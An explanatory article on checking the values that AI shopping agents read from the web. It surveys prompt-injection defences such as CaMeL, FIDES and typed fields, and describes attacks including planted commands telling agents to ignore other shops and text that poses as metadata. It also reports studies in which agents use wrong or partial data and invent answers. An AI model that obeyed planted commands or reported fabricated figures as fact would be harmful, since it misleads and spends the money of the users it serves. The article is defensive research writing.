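# Data-integrity controls for AI agents that act on web content

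## How a wrong value reaches an agent's decision

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as opening a web page or filling in an order form, and ordinary code carries them out. People use agents to compare prices, book travel, reorder stock and compile reports. According to Search Engine Journal, Shopify's president told investors in February 2026 that orders from AI-powered search had grown fifteenfold since January 2025. But OpenAI has since moved purchases out of its chat window and into retailers' own apps.

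Agents that act on web content rely on data from web pages and from APIs, the interfaces through which one program requests data from another. Here, a value is a single piece of this data, such as a price, a stock level, a delivery date or a telephone number. A value is wrong if it differs from the truth in a way that matters to the task. Wrong values are either false, because somebody meant to deceive, or corrupted, because a page went out of date or a program misread it. Data-integrity controls are the checks that stop wrong values before an agent uses them to spend money or file a report. They are separate from defences against instruction injection, in which an attacker plants text that the model mistakes for a command.

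### From page to purchase

Suppose a user asks an agent to buy a specific new 27-inch monitor from whichever shop sells it cheapest. The monitor usually sells for about €259.

The agent first fetches offers, each of which is one merchant's price for one product on stated terms. The harness, the ordinary code that runs the model's tool calls, downloads product pages or queries a shop's API. The price can already be missing at this step. BeSeenByAI, which sells services to make websites more visible to AI systems, audited 1,101 pricing pages and found that 32.8% showed no price to an automated reader, according to The News International's *Your AI shopping assistant may be quoting prices stores never posted*. Roughly four in ten of those sellers withheld the price on purpose, to quote it in a sales call or because it varied with usage. The rest did not intend to withhold it. Most of their pages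 contained no usable price, and about 13% loaded it through JavaScript, which runs in a browser but not in a basic page fetch.

An agent that finds no price on a product's own site may look for one elsewhere, and the user sees a number either way. Search Engine Journal's *AI Agents Are Failing To Read B2B Pricing, Study Warns* reports that the company Siteline tested a Claude agent on 100 business software products. When the agent could not reach a site or read its prices, it often turned to third-party pages that may have been out of date.

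The next step is extraction, by either a parser or a language model. A parser is fixed code that looks for a particular element of the page. It is repeatable but breaks when the shop rearranges its layout. A language model handles new layouts but may return a plausible number that belongs to something else on the page or appears nowhere on it. The output of either method goes into a record with named fields such as product, price and currency. The harness then applies schema validation, which checks that the record has the required fields, types and formats. In the comparison step, the agent ranks the offers from the records that pass, then acts on the top-ranked one, in this case by placing an order.

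Comparing offers can make errors more harmful, because an agent looking for the lowest price favors prices that are wrongly low. If each of 20 offers independently has a 2% chance of showing a price that is drastically too low, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about 33%, and that offer will probably win. An error that makes a price too high can cause the user to miss a good deal without anyone noticing.

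Two of the records in the monitor search are wrong. Record A comes from an honest shop whose page shows "249,00 €", with a decimal comma. The parser drops the comma and gets 24900, then a faulty conversion step divides by 1,000 instead of 100, so the record holds €24.90. Record B comes from a seller who advertises the monitor at €219 but does not intend to supply it at that price, and the parser copies the advertised figure correctly.

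| Field | Schema rule | Record A | Record B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product number | 13 digits with a valid check digit | passes | passes |
| Price | a number above 0 and at most 10,000 | 24.90 | 219.00 |
| Currency | EUR, GBP or USD | EUR | EUR |
| Condition | new, used or refurbished | new | new |
| In stock | true or false | true | true |
| Time of reading | a valid date and time | passes | passes |

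### What a schema can exclude

The rules in the table catch errors of form that a harness without a schema would pass into the comparison. A type rule rejects "call for price" in a field that needs a number. A range rule rejects a negative price, and an enumeration (a closed list of permitted entries) rejects "euros" where the list has only EUR. The check digit at the end of a barcode number exposes a single mistyped digit.

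The same rules accept any wrong value that has the right form. They accept USD as the currency even when the shop charges in pounds, and another product's barcode number because its check digit is valid. They also accept a valid date that is a month old.

A minimum price of €50 would catch Record A, but the schema probably also has to accept cables and adapters at €5. A minimum that applied only to monitors would work better, but setting it requires knowing what monitors cost. Such a minimum is an anomaly bound written as a schema rule. An anomaly bound is a limit outside which the harness holds a value back or flags it.

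No such rule can distinguish record B from a genuine offer. A seller might sell the monitor for €219 one morning and post the same price as bait the next. The two records would differ only in the time of reading, so a rule that checks only the record must accept both or reject both. Adding more fields does not help, since the seller fills those in too. To separate the two cases, the harness needs evidence from outside the record, about the seller, the market or what happens at checkout.

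Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RITE*, use the term silent error for a result that is wrong for the task but plausible and schema-valid, with no signal of failure. In their tests on e-commerce workflows, such errors roughly halved the share of tasks that models completed. An explicit failure, such as a timeout, gives the agent a reason to try again, but after a silent error the wrong value enters the agent's history like any other, and later steps build on it.

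### The kinds of wrong value

When a value is false at the source, as in Record B, the agent's own processing isn't at fault, and better extraction can't correct the value. Search Engine Journal's *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* gives another example, a test listing for a scented candle at $6 beside others at $24 to $40. Whole shops can also be fake. Podqi, a brand-protection company, analysed almost 6,800 answers from three AI systems and found problematic websites in 15% of Perplexity's, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's, according to Heute's *Black Friday*. In 57% of those cases, the assistant explicitly recommended buying from the site. Podqi sells protection against such sites, so its count deserves some caution.

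Some wrong values are stale, meaning they were once correct. The software directory Toolradar (2026) found Claude giving $20, the price of ChatGPT Plus, as the entry price for ChatGPT when a cheaper plan, Go, already cost $8. Stock information also goes stale. When the BBC asked four assistants for the best Black Friday deal on a 55-inch television, ChatGPT's "safest" choice came from two retailers whose own sites said they no longer listed the set, as newmoney's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude και Alexa* reports. A company can also hold a current and an outdated value at the same time. The software-testing firm QAwerk found a sales funnel in which two components kept separate copies of the same plan data with slightly different prices, so an agent could choose a plan at one price and find another at checkout. Stale values are especially hard for an agent to detect. Zhang and colleagues include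 staleness in their taxonomy of silent errors but left it out of their benchmark, because recognising it takes earlier or dated evidence that the agent in their set-up does not have.

A value can also be the right kind of number but belong to the wrong item. In the BBC's test, a side panel next to ChatGPT's recommendation of a 55-inch TCL television showed prices for the 50-inch version, from £379 to £814. Zhang and colleagues call this an entity near-duplicate, a similar but incorrect real item, and they distinguish it from confusion between neighbouring categories or between a category and its parent. For the monitor, the near-duplicate might be last year's model, or the same panel without the height-adjustable stand.

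Units, currencies and pack sizes can cause errors even when every digit is correct. A trade supplier that lists the monitor at €219 before 19% value-added tax will charge €260.61 for it. In a test reported in Which?'s *Can you get a good deal using AI this Black Friday?* (2025), Perplexity quoted a British shopper one air-fryer deal in US dollars. An agent can also misjudge value because it never fetched the pack size. Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University had eight language models choose between coffee products in a simulated shop where each detail took a separate request. Given a vaguely worded goal, the models picked the lowest price per weight in 89% of sessions when requests were free, and in 29% when each carried a simulated cost of $10. They often did not request the package weight, Market Business News' *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices* reports. When the goal named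 the lowest price per weight, the figures were 94% and 83%. The paper has not been peer reviewed and the $10 charge is artificial, but the experiment shows that an agent can have the correct sticker price and still be wrong about which packet is cheaper by weight.

Extraction can also take a number from the wrong element of the right page. The monitor's product page may also show a crossed-out former price, the price of an extended warranty, related products and an offer of twelve instalments of €21.58. The €21.58 would pass the schema just as €24.90 did. Leaving an element out has a similar effect. A practical test by the technology magazine t3n, summarised by Heute, found that assistants omitted shipping costs.

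The last kind arises when an agent calls an API. Many web services ignore parameters they do not recognise and return a normal response. An agent might send "condition=new" to a service that expects "item_condition=new". The service drops the filter and returns both new and refurbished monitors, including a refurbished one at €189. If the harness then writes "new" into every record, as though the service had applied the filter, the refurbished monitor's record is wrong even though the response was accurate. Similarly, if the service ignores a request to sort by price, the first result may not be the cheapest.

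### Misses and false alarms

Any check on these values can pass a wrong value (a miss) or flag a true one (a false alarm). Schema validation misses both monitor records. A rule that flagged any price more than 10% below €259 would catch both, but it would also flag every genuine 15% sale, which is what the user sent the agent to find.

The miss rate is a share of the wrong records, while the false-alarm rate is a share of the true ones. When wrong values are rare, most flagged records can therefore be true even if the false-alarm rate is low. If 20 of 1,000 records are wrong, a check that catches 15 of them and flags 5% of the 980 true records has a miss rate of 25%, and 49 of the 64 records it flags are true. Rechecking flagged records with a second automatic lookup costs far less than having an employee do it.

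### How often assistants give wrong prices

Most of the available figures come from companies with a commercial interest in the results, and they concern chat assistants answering price questions. These studies do not measure the error rate of an agent that reads live product pages, which will be different.

The News International reports that Product.ai, a shopping-information company, checked 913 verifiable price answers from AI assistants and found that 85% matched the current listed price. The other answers, about 137, had a median error of $300. The size of that error partly reflects the products the researchers asked about, since a $300 error is more likely on a laptop than on a €259 monitor. menow.fr's *Vous utilisez Gemini pour acheter ?* describes what appears to be the same study, which put 200 shopping questions five times each to ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Perplexity, for 4,000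 answers in all, on goods that included phones, laptops and televisions.

The two accounts also disagree on how many questions produced at least one factual conflict between answers. menow.fr reports 78% (89% for questions about price), while The News International reports 86%. The higher figure may come from another edition. Suspiciously, it also matches a figure in Product.ai's *43% of U.S. Online Shoppers Are Using AI to Shop* (2026), the share of AI-using shoppers who said they verify recommendations elsewhere. That release presents the company's own product as a "verified layer" for shopping answers, so Product.ai benefits from results that make unverified answers look bad. A conflict between two assistants doesn't necessarily mean that one is wrong, since they can quote different shops. It is more telling when an assistant contradicts itself. When asked the same question five times,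 Gemini did so on 30% of questions, Claude on 26%, ChatGPT on 20% and Perplexity, which always searches the web, on 8%.

BeSeenByAI's researchers asked ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity, with web search on, what 136 brands cost when no price appeared anywhere on the brands' websites. About 78.5% of the responses stated a price anyway. The assistants gave different figures for 39.2% of the sites where answers could be compared, and the researchers checked all 38 of these cases by hand. In ten, an assistant gave a wrong number for the right company, and in six it priced a different business with the same name. Another seventeen compared different plans or billing periods, four had effectively identical figures, and one was the researchers' own data error. Only 16 of the 38 cases were therefore plain mistakes by an assistant, or about one comparable site in six. The researchers ran the test only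 once. The assistants disagreed about six times less often where a price was clearly visible on the page, which suggests that much of the problem starts when the assistant fetches the page.

Other counts vary widely, mostly because they measure different things. CostBench's *How Accurately Does a Search-Grounded AI Model Quote Software Pricing?* compared answers on 110 software products with its own price records. Monthly prices matched for 81% of products, but the cost for a team of 25 matched for only 34%. The most common failure was an invented total, though several mismatches came from errors in CostBench's records. Toolradar reports that only 20.5% of 210 answers named the current starting price, but 65% hedged or declined. Of the answers that committed to a number, 42% were wrong. AIBuilder Marketplace's *8 of 17 AI answers quoted a price we could not find* (2026) notes that an amount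 missing from the vendor's pricing page may come from another page or region, or from converting an annual price to a monthly one.

The tests by organisations with no such product to sell are small. Which?, the British consumer group, tried three chatbots on air fryers over two days in November 2025. Gemini's prices for one model were £20 too high, and Perplexity made the deal look better than it was. For its television search, the BBC asked four free tools one question, which was not a strict scientific test. These tests confirm that the errors happen but are too small to show how often. The errors are not limited to prices. Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time* covers 178 prompts about brands, and only 64% of the telephone numbers matched the brand's own customer service page.

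When these studies score answers, they generally treat the seller's listed price as correct. By that standard, Record A would be wrong and Record B, the monitor at €219 that nobody will deliver, would be correct.

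## Why defences against injected instructions let wrong values through

Much of the research on protecting agents from web content deals with instruction injection. Some of the resulting defences are very effective, but they would not have stopped Record B. Several of their designers acknowledge this limit and exclude false information from the scope of their defences.

### A changed task or a changed result

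Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025) formally describe how an injection works in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*. The model receives a prompt p, which states the task, joined to outside data d, and computes a response F(p ‖ d). Because p and d arrive as one run of text, the model can act on a command hidden in d as if it were part of p. An injection is any input that makes the model depart from the task in p. If d contains a wrong value, the model still carries out p, but its response is wrong because d is wrong.

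In the monitor search, a dishonest seller could win the order in two ways. The seller could write in the product description that AI agents must ignore all other shops, and an agent that obeys stops looking for the cheapest offer. The seller could also just enter a false price of 219 in the price field. An agent that believes this price still compares every offer, picks the lowest and places the order, exactly as the user asked.

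*Attacks by Content* (Schlichtkrull, 2025) uses the term "attack by content" for misleading an agent with false information and no planted command, and shows by experiment that such attacks work on a wide range of models. The paper compares two advertisements for £100 airline tickets. One commands the agent to ignore competitors even if they are cheaper. The other promises to refund 90% of the price after three days. The second ticket costs £10 if the promise is true, in which case the agent should probably buy it, and £100 if the promise is false. The wording is the same either way, so a defence that examines only the wording can't tell whether the promise is true.

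An injection and a false fact can also cause the same harm. In an example from OpenAI, an injection leads an agent to recommend a less suitable apartment, and a false rent in the listing could do the same. The distinction between them matters because it determines what a defence has to look for.

### Detectors and model training

A detector is a classifier that flags incoming text resembling a planted command. Developers can also train the model to follow the user's instructions and treat everything else as data. Neither method stops a wrong value such as "219.00", because it contains no command to flag or ignore.

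*Standing, Not Truth* (Louck, Dvir and Stulman, 2026) examines why each of twelve published defences lets a false claim through. One of them, PARSE, scores every sentence of a retrieved document by how much it reads like an instruction, and leaves any sentence that scores below 0.3 unchanged. A plain statement of a price would score very low. SecAlign, a training method, counts an attack as successful if the model responds to an injected instruction instead of processing it as part of the data. A model that reads a false price of €219 and ranks the offer first has processed the price as data, so SecAlign's definition does not count this as a successful attack.

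A better detector would have the same difficulty. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective injections now resemble social engineering, and that filters usually miss them because detecting them becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the necessary context. Schlichtkrull cites evidence that even human experts judge deceit from wording alone no better than chance. A price gives them less evidence than a paragraph does. A detector that flagged prices too low for their product would be an anomaly bound.

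Other defences examine the agent's behaviour, and Louck and colleagues describe three of them. Task Shield extracts directives from what the agent reads and scores whether each one serves the user's goal. MELON hides the user's task and flags any tool call the agent makes anyway. AttriGuard weakens a piece of outside content and checks whether the agent's decision changes.

A false price contains no directive for Task Shield to extract. MELON has no reason to flag the agent's purchase, because the purchase depends on the user's task. AttriGuard could detect that the price changed the decision, but prices are supposed to affect purchasing decisions. The AttriGuard paper accepts this kind of influence and gives the example of an agent told to email Alice if a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, where the page legitimately determines who gets the message.

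Louck and colleagues conclude that none of the twelve defences distinguishes a false claim about a competitor from ordinary marketing, and they propose checking whether the publisher is entitled to make the claim. A false price is even harder to detect, because every seller is entitled to state its own price.

### Separating planning from reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) argues that detection and training are likely to remain unreliable, and that developers should restrict what an agent can do once it has read untrusted content. In the paper's plan-then-execute pattern, the model commits to a fixed list of actions before it reads any untrusted content. The paper gives the example of an assistant that emails the day's schedule to the user's boss. A command hidden in a calendar entry can't add an action or change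 the recipient, but it can change the body of the email in any way the attacker likes.

The dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023, uses two models. A planning model reads the user's request and chooses the actions, while a reading model with no tools processes outside content. The reading model stores its results in variables, which the planning model can pass by name without seeing their contents. Ordinary code fills in the contents when it runs a tool call.

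To buy the monitor, the planning model might write a plan to fetch offers from 20 shops, have the reading model extract each price, and order from the shop with the lowest. The reading model extracts 219.00 from the dishonest seller's page. Code selects this as the lowest price, and the agent orders from that seller. The separation prevents the page from changing the plan, but the seller gets the order through the price it lists, with every step following the plan.

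Separation can also turn an injection into a wrong value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches for invoices and has an isolated model answer yes or no for each file. A malicious file can at worst make that model answer yes when it should answer no, and the attacker could get the same answer by supplying an actual invoice. In a price comparison, a command on the seller's page might cause the reading model to report €219 when the page shows €259. The attacker can't control the agent's actions this way, but a false price still enters the comparison. A developer who adopts the pattern therefore has even more reason to check values, because they are the remaining way for an attacker to influence the agent.

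### CaMeL and the tracking of origins

Origin tracking labels data, and ordinary code uses those labels to decide whether a tool call may go ahead. Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) on this idea in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, explains how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a program in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs the program and calls the tools. When the reading model extracts a value, the interpreter stores it with tags for where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that the system does not modify the model, so companies can use it with models whose internals they cannot access.

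In the monitor search, these tags could stop the user's home address from reaching a party that does not need it, but they cannot stop the agent from accepting the false €219 price. The price is correctly tagged as coming from the seller's page, and any policy that lets the agent shop has to accept prices from sellers. A false price also follows the same path through the program as a true one. Schlichtkrull notes that CaMeL's own designers place attacks with "no consequences on the data flow" outside the scope of such defences.

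Finer tracking has the same problem. AuthGraph, another system that Louck and colleagues reviewed, records which tool supplied each argument of a call and compares it with the tool that should have supplied it. Its designers acknowledge that the check passes if an attacker has corrupted the data at the expected source.

Louck and colleagues also describe a dilemma in any task where the agent has to choose something. If a user asks a coding agent to add a software package without naming one, the agent can only get the name from the catalogue. A policy that requires the name to come from the user blocks the task, but a policy that accepts names from the catalogue also accepts the attacker's package. The monitor search poses the same dilemma, because the user doesn't know which shop is cheapest or what it charges.

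*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that attaches integrity labels to data. FIDES can use a simple label that marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted. It can also use a richer label that lists every party that could have written the data. Combined data gets every party on either list, so an average of prices from shops A and B has the label {A, B}. Neither kind of label records whether a value is true. With the simple kind, every price from the public web is untrusted, so the label doesn't distinguish honest shops from dishonest ones.

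FIDES can also consider how much information a value can carry. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit, and Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy might accept such an answer in a consequential action even if it came from untrusted content. One bit is too little for a command, but it is enough to give the wrong answer to "Is this the cheapest offer?" A price in whole cents up to €10,000 has a million possible values, or about 20 bits, and the seller needs only one false price to win the order.

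These systems also rely on the agent's own tools. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) states the usual assumption that the user, the planning model and the tool implementations are trustworthy. This assumption fails in Record A even without an attacker, because the faulty parser and conversion step are part of the agent's tools.

In *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026) rate defences on several properties. They give CaMeL full marks for instruction integrity, which means that only the user's instructions lead to actions, and for data-flow integrity, which limits where data can go, but none for judgment integrity. An agent has judgment integrity if adding task-irrelevant material δ to data d does not change its decision J on a query q, so that J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d). Their example of δ is self-praise in a paper that an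 agent is reviewing.

Qu and colleagues consider judgment integrity the least developed of their properties, because an agent has to read the data that might mislead it. But even perfect judgment integrity would not protect an agent from a false price. The price is highly relevant to a search for the cheapest monitor, and a perfect reasoner with only the sellers' pages would also choose the €219 offer.

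### Typed fields in a shopping agent

A planning model that never sees outside content can't base its decisions on it, which rules out many useful tasks. Jacob and colleagues relax the separation with type-directed privilege separation. The reading model may pass information to the model that acts, but only as integers, floating-point numbers, true-or-false values and choices from a list the developer fixed in advance, or as records and short arrays of these. Free text can't pass, and a number can't express a command, so injected instructions don't reach the model that acts.

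The €24.90 in Record A and the €219 in Record B are both valid floating-point numbers, so both could get through. Jacob and colleagues place attacks that use "incorrect/bogus inputs" outside their threat model because such inputs don't alter the underlying task. They also list manipulation through misinformation among the method's limitations.

One of their test cases is a shopping agent in WebShop, a simulated store with roughly 1.2 million products. The attacker writes a product review containing a command meant to stop the agent from buying that product. In the protected version, the reading model turns each review into two integers from 0 to 10, one for how strongly the review supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The acting model gets the median of each score and the number of reviews. The acting model reads the rest of the product page directly, including the price.

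The researchers ran 500 shopping requests five times each with GPT-4o. They counted an attack as successful if, in three of the five runs, it made the agent visit the page of a product it would otherwise have chosen and then select something else. The attack success rate was 31.7% against the unprotected agent and zero against the protected one. The protection did not reduce ordinary performance, since the agent earned full marks on 22.4% of requests with it and 21.8% without it. Losing free text reduces performance more on other tasks. A bug-fixing agent solved 45.0% of its problems with similar protection, compared with 68.3% without it.

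Because the price bypasses the typed fields, the experiment did not test false prices. The design also lets a seller plant a command in the product description, which the acting model reads in full. A developer could block such commands by reducing the description and price to typed fields as well, but the seller could still advertise the monitor at €219.

The medians give some protection against false reviews. If a product has nine honest reviews, adding one dishonest score of 10 has little effect on the median, but adding ten would make it 10. This protection comes from combining several opinions of the same product, not from the typed fields, which would allow the same calculation even if most of the scores were dishonest.

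### Text that passes for metadata

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes agent data injection, an attack that falls between instruction injection and a plain false value. The data an agent receives usually combines metadata, such as a comment author's name or a button's identifier, with free text that outsiders write. The tool or platform supplies the metadata, and outsiders can't edit it. Formatting marks the boundary between the two, but a language model interprets formatting less strictly than a parser does, so an attacker can write free text that the model mistakes for metadata. The agent continues with the user's task, but relies on an author's name or identifier that the attacker made up.

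They tested 108 of these attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as email, banking and travel planning, and compared them with 935 instruction injections. The agent ran on GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. Instruction injections succeeded in 0.0–0.7% of cases across the set-ups. The rate was 0.2% with no added defence, which suggests the model's training already stopped nearly all of them.

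Agent data injection succeeded in 49.1% of cases against the same undefended agent and in 50.0% with a detector in place, which caught none of the 108 attacks. A plan-then-execute system reduced the success rate to 40.7%, and CaMeL's two-model design without its policies reduced it to 25.0%.

CaMeL's strictest setting stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks, compared with 86.5% with no added defence. The normal setting let 23.1% of attacks through, which Choi and colleagues attributed to a bug that dropped the tags when the reading model extracted a value. The strict setting's success does not carry over to false prices. Correct tags expose a forged author's name because it comes from free text, but they don't expose a false price because it is in the field where the seller is supposed to put a price.

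Agent data injection matters for data integrity because checks on sources rely on metadata. A harness needs the seller's identity to apply a shop's reputation to an offer, and a date to reject an old price. If the model supplies these details from reading the page, a seller may be able to pass off an offer as another shop's. But the attack misleads only the model and leaves the underlying data structure intact. Ordinary code can therefore copy the seller's identity and the date from the fields of an API response, or note the web address it contacted, and attach these to the record. This is less reliable when a marketplace page names the seller only in running text.

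Choi and colleagues also tried adding random codes to field names so that an attacker could not imitate them, which reduced the attacks' success rate to 28.7%. The attacks that still worked added a false entry to a list that the agent processed as a whole. When an agent picks the lowest of 20 offers, one false entry could change the result. The harness can prevent this by building the list of offers in code and counting the entries.

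### The two problems compared

The two problems also differ in what a defence can guarantee. OpenAI wrote of an agent that browses the open web that prompt injection, much like online scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). Stronger guarantees are possible for agents with restricted actions. FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo when Costa and colleagues gave it suitable policies. Its protection comes from code that checks labels, so it doesn't depend on how an attacker words a command. Similar code can establish where a price came from, but the origin doesn't show that the seller will honour it.

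| | Injected instruction | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| What the attacker writes | A command, open or disguised | A false fact, such as a price; a corrupted value needs no attacker |
| What changes | The task that the agent carries out | The result of the user's own task |
| Whether the text alone can reveal it | Often, although disguised commands get past detectors | Only if the value is impossible, such as a negative price |
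| What evidence a check needs | Which text came from the user and which came from outside | Facts from outside the record, such as other shops' prices, past prices or the total at checkout |
| What guarantee is possible | None from detectors or training; separation and labels can stop outside text from choosing actions, usually at some cost in completed tasks | None that the value is true; the harness can limit how much the agent spends on it |

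### How the defences help each other

Defences against injection leave data in a form that makes its values easier to check. If the reading model has to return the price as a number and the currency as a choice from a fixed list, the harness can convert currencies, calculate a median across shops and compare each offer with a limit. It couldn't do this reliably with a phrase such as "now only 219 while stocks last". The developer still has to choose the right fields, because a record with a single price field won't show that one shop's figure excludes delivery or value-added tax. Numeric fields for delivery, tax and pack size let the harness compare more without giving a seller any new way to issue commands.

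Origin labels can provide the information needed to judge sources by reputation. CaMeL's source tags and the richer labels in FIDES identify particular parties, so the harness can look up the past accuracy of the shop that supplied a price. A simple trusted/untrusted label is too coarse, because it would mark every shop as untrusted. FIDES can also label each field of a record separately. On a marketplace, for example, the platform might supply the product number and the seller the price, and the two may deserve different levels of trust. When the agent calculates an average from several shops, the label keeps all their names, so the harness can recalculate the figure without a shop that has a poor record.

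Checks on values also make injection defences more useful. Suppose a command on a product page gets past a detector and causes the model reading the page to return €24.90 for a €259 monitor. Typed fields limit the damage to that one number. A comparison with other shops' prices can flag the error, whether it came from a command, a false price on the page or a misread decimal comma.

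## What models do with a wrong value, and why the check belongs in the harness

Studies since 2024 have found that language models often overlook silent errors, and that many models use a value even after a check has flagged it. If a developer skips the extra code and relies on the model to question wrong values as it reads them, the model may therefore accept the €24.90 monitor price in Record A, even though it has enough information about typical prices to question it.

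### How often models notice

*Tools Fail* (Sun, Min et al., 2024) gave five models arithmetic problems along with wrong answers from a rigged calculator. The models tended to copy the wrong answers, sometimes with an invented justification, and did much worse than with no calculator. A one-line warning that the tool could be wrong helped most of them, and raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 46% to 81% when it reasoned step by step. However, a model can't work out a shop's current price for itself the way it can work out 9 × (20 + 7).

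*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice errors partway through a longer task. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated environments, including travel booking and share trading, and in each faulty run one tool call went wrong. Three of the faults produced an error message: a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed parameter. In the fourth, the tool returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number 20–60% off or a list with an item missing. The agents treated 91.3% of the error messages as problems, but only 58.8% of the wrong values. They also treated 26.8% of sound results as problems.

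If 20 of 1,000 records were wrong, agents with these rates would catch about 12 of them and also flag about 263 correct ones. The rates for prices could differ, and Kraishan could only count problems that an agent mentioned in writing. Even so, a harness that acted on every doubt an agent expressed would mostly recheck correct data.

Kraishan also told agents to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. The instruction made no measurable difference. Agents noticed 60.6% of the wrong values without it and 59.6% with it. Kraishan suggests that the warning worked for Sun and colleagues because their models only had to judge one output, whereas these agents had to spot an error while carrying out a plan. Kraishan tested the instruction on only two versions of one model, so another wording or model might do better.

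Missing data is especially easy to overlook. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) ran four agents on tasks with real files and databases and made tool calls fail in different ways. When the system denied access to a file, the agents usually admitted that they couldn't get the data, and they gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 15.3% of runs. When a tool returned only part of the data, they gave such answers in 38.3% of runs. One agent received half the rows of a table and reported total revenue of $32,000, but the true total was $48,750. Kaynar and colleagues call this silent ingestion, because the agent accepts the data on first contact and builds its answer on it. The same thing would happen in the monitor search if an API returned 20 of a shop's 50 offers and the agent picked the cheapest of the 20.

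An instruction never to invent data reduced wrong or unsupported answers from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but did not reduce them when the data was partial. An agent that treats partial data as complete won't identify its answer as invented.

It is less clear whether more reasoning helps. In Kraishan's tests, models trained to reason at length detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their ordinary counterparts. They changed course more often after detecting a fault, but were no better at completing the task. Kaynar and colleagues found that wrong or unsupported answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when agents had to act without writing out any reasoning. The two results may be compatible, since Kraishan's ordinary models were also told to work step by step. Some written reasoning seems to help an agent check its data, but training a model to reason longer doesn't necessarily improve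 that checking.

### From noticing to a correct answer

An agent that notices an error still has to correct it. RITE, the e-commerce benchmark that Zhang and colleagues built, tracks agents from the wrong value to the final answer. It covers 167 points where a value affected the outcome, taken from nine of a company's internal workflows for tasks such as recommending products and coaching live-stream sellers. Each case has three versions, and the agent inherits the same history of tool calls in all of them. The last value is correct in one version, wrong but plausible in another and replaced by an open failure in the third. The agent then has up to 25 steps to finish the task, and it can always get the true value by repeating the original tool call.

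The ten models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, completed 72–83% of tasks when the value was correct. They completed 51–56% when the value was missing (an open failure) and 28–40% when it was wrong (a silent error).

Zhang and colleagues divide recovery into three stages, and agents failed at each of them:

- **Noticing.** Depending on the model, agents questioned the wrong value and did something about it in only 21–34% of runs.
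- **Fetching again.** Agents called the original tool again in 147 of 1,575 runs, or about 9%. Those that noticed a problem completed 65.5% of tasks if they fetched the value again and 38.7% if they didn't.
- **Using the correction.** About a third of the agents that noticed the problem and fetched the value again still failed. One recovered the correct start and end times of a live stream, used them to download the comments, then replaced them with a ten-minute window of its own and chose the wrong comment.

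Agents noticed shifted numbers more often than any other kind of error, in 34.2% of runs, but completed only 22.4% of those tasks. In about a third of the numeric cases, the shift was harmless because the wrong number led to the same business decision as the right one. For example, average watch times of 64 and 77 seconds both exceeded a threshold of 60. Errors near the start of a workflow did more damage than those near the end, perhaps because more steps depended on them, even though agents noticed them more often. Prices enter a shopping task near the start, so it makes sense to check them on arrival.

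The researchers also tried a remedy called State Checker, which tells the model to treat every tool result as possibly unreliable and consider whether to verify it before using it. All three models noticed more errors and fetched values again more often, and GLM-5.2 did so more than three times as often. Task success improved only modestly, and it did not improve at all for Claude Opus 4.8.

These success rates may be too low, because the language model that graded the answers accepted 69 of a sample of 100, while a majority of human graders accepted 89. The same model graded all three versions of each case, so comparisons between the versions are more reliable than the rates themselves. RITE is also easier for agents than the web is, because a shop that posts a false price will usually show the same price when the agent looks again.

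### Proving that a result is wrong

A harness can send further queries and compare the answers, which a model reading a single response can't do. Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026), in *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, use this method in SilentGuard, a system that targets APIs that ignore part of a request, as in the refurbished monitor at €189. The researchers sent requests with plausible mistakes to 15 public research APIs, and 11 ignored part of at least one request. The worst returned a count 691 times too large.

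SilentGuard's main test for counts relies on an exact identity, an equation that must hold if the API applies its filters correctly. Let N be the number of items that the API reports, F the full set of conditions, C one of those conditions and F′ the conditions without C. Then:

N(F) + N(F′ and not C) = N(F′)

Suppose a shop's catalogue has 60 monitors that measure 27 inches, 45 of them new and 15 used or refurbished. The agent requests the number of new 27-inch monitors. If the API applies both filters, it returns 45. The harness then requests two more counts, and gets 15 for 27-inch monitors that are not new and 60 for all 27-inch monitors. The equation holds because 45 + 15 = 60.

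Now suppose the agent uses the wrong name for the condition filter, so the API ignores it. The API then returns 60 for new monitors, 60 for monitors that are not new, and 60 for the total. Since 60 + 60 is not 60, the harness can detect that the filtered counts are unreliable. It can't calculate the right answer from them, because subtracting the not-new count from the total gives zero, which is also wrong.

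SilentGuard repeats the test for each condition, which takes two extra queries per condition, or four in this example. It can also use simpler exact checks:

- **Parameter names.** If the API publishes a list of valid parameters, the harness rejects any request that uses a name outside it. This would stop "condition=new" before it reached a service that expects "item_condition=new".
- **Swapped values.** The harness changes the value of a filter, for example from new to used. If the count stays the same, the API probably ignored the filter. This caught 26 of the 28 ignored filter names in the tests on public APIs.
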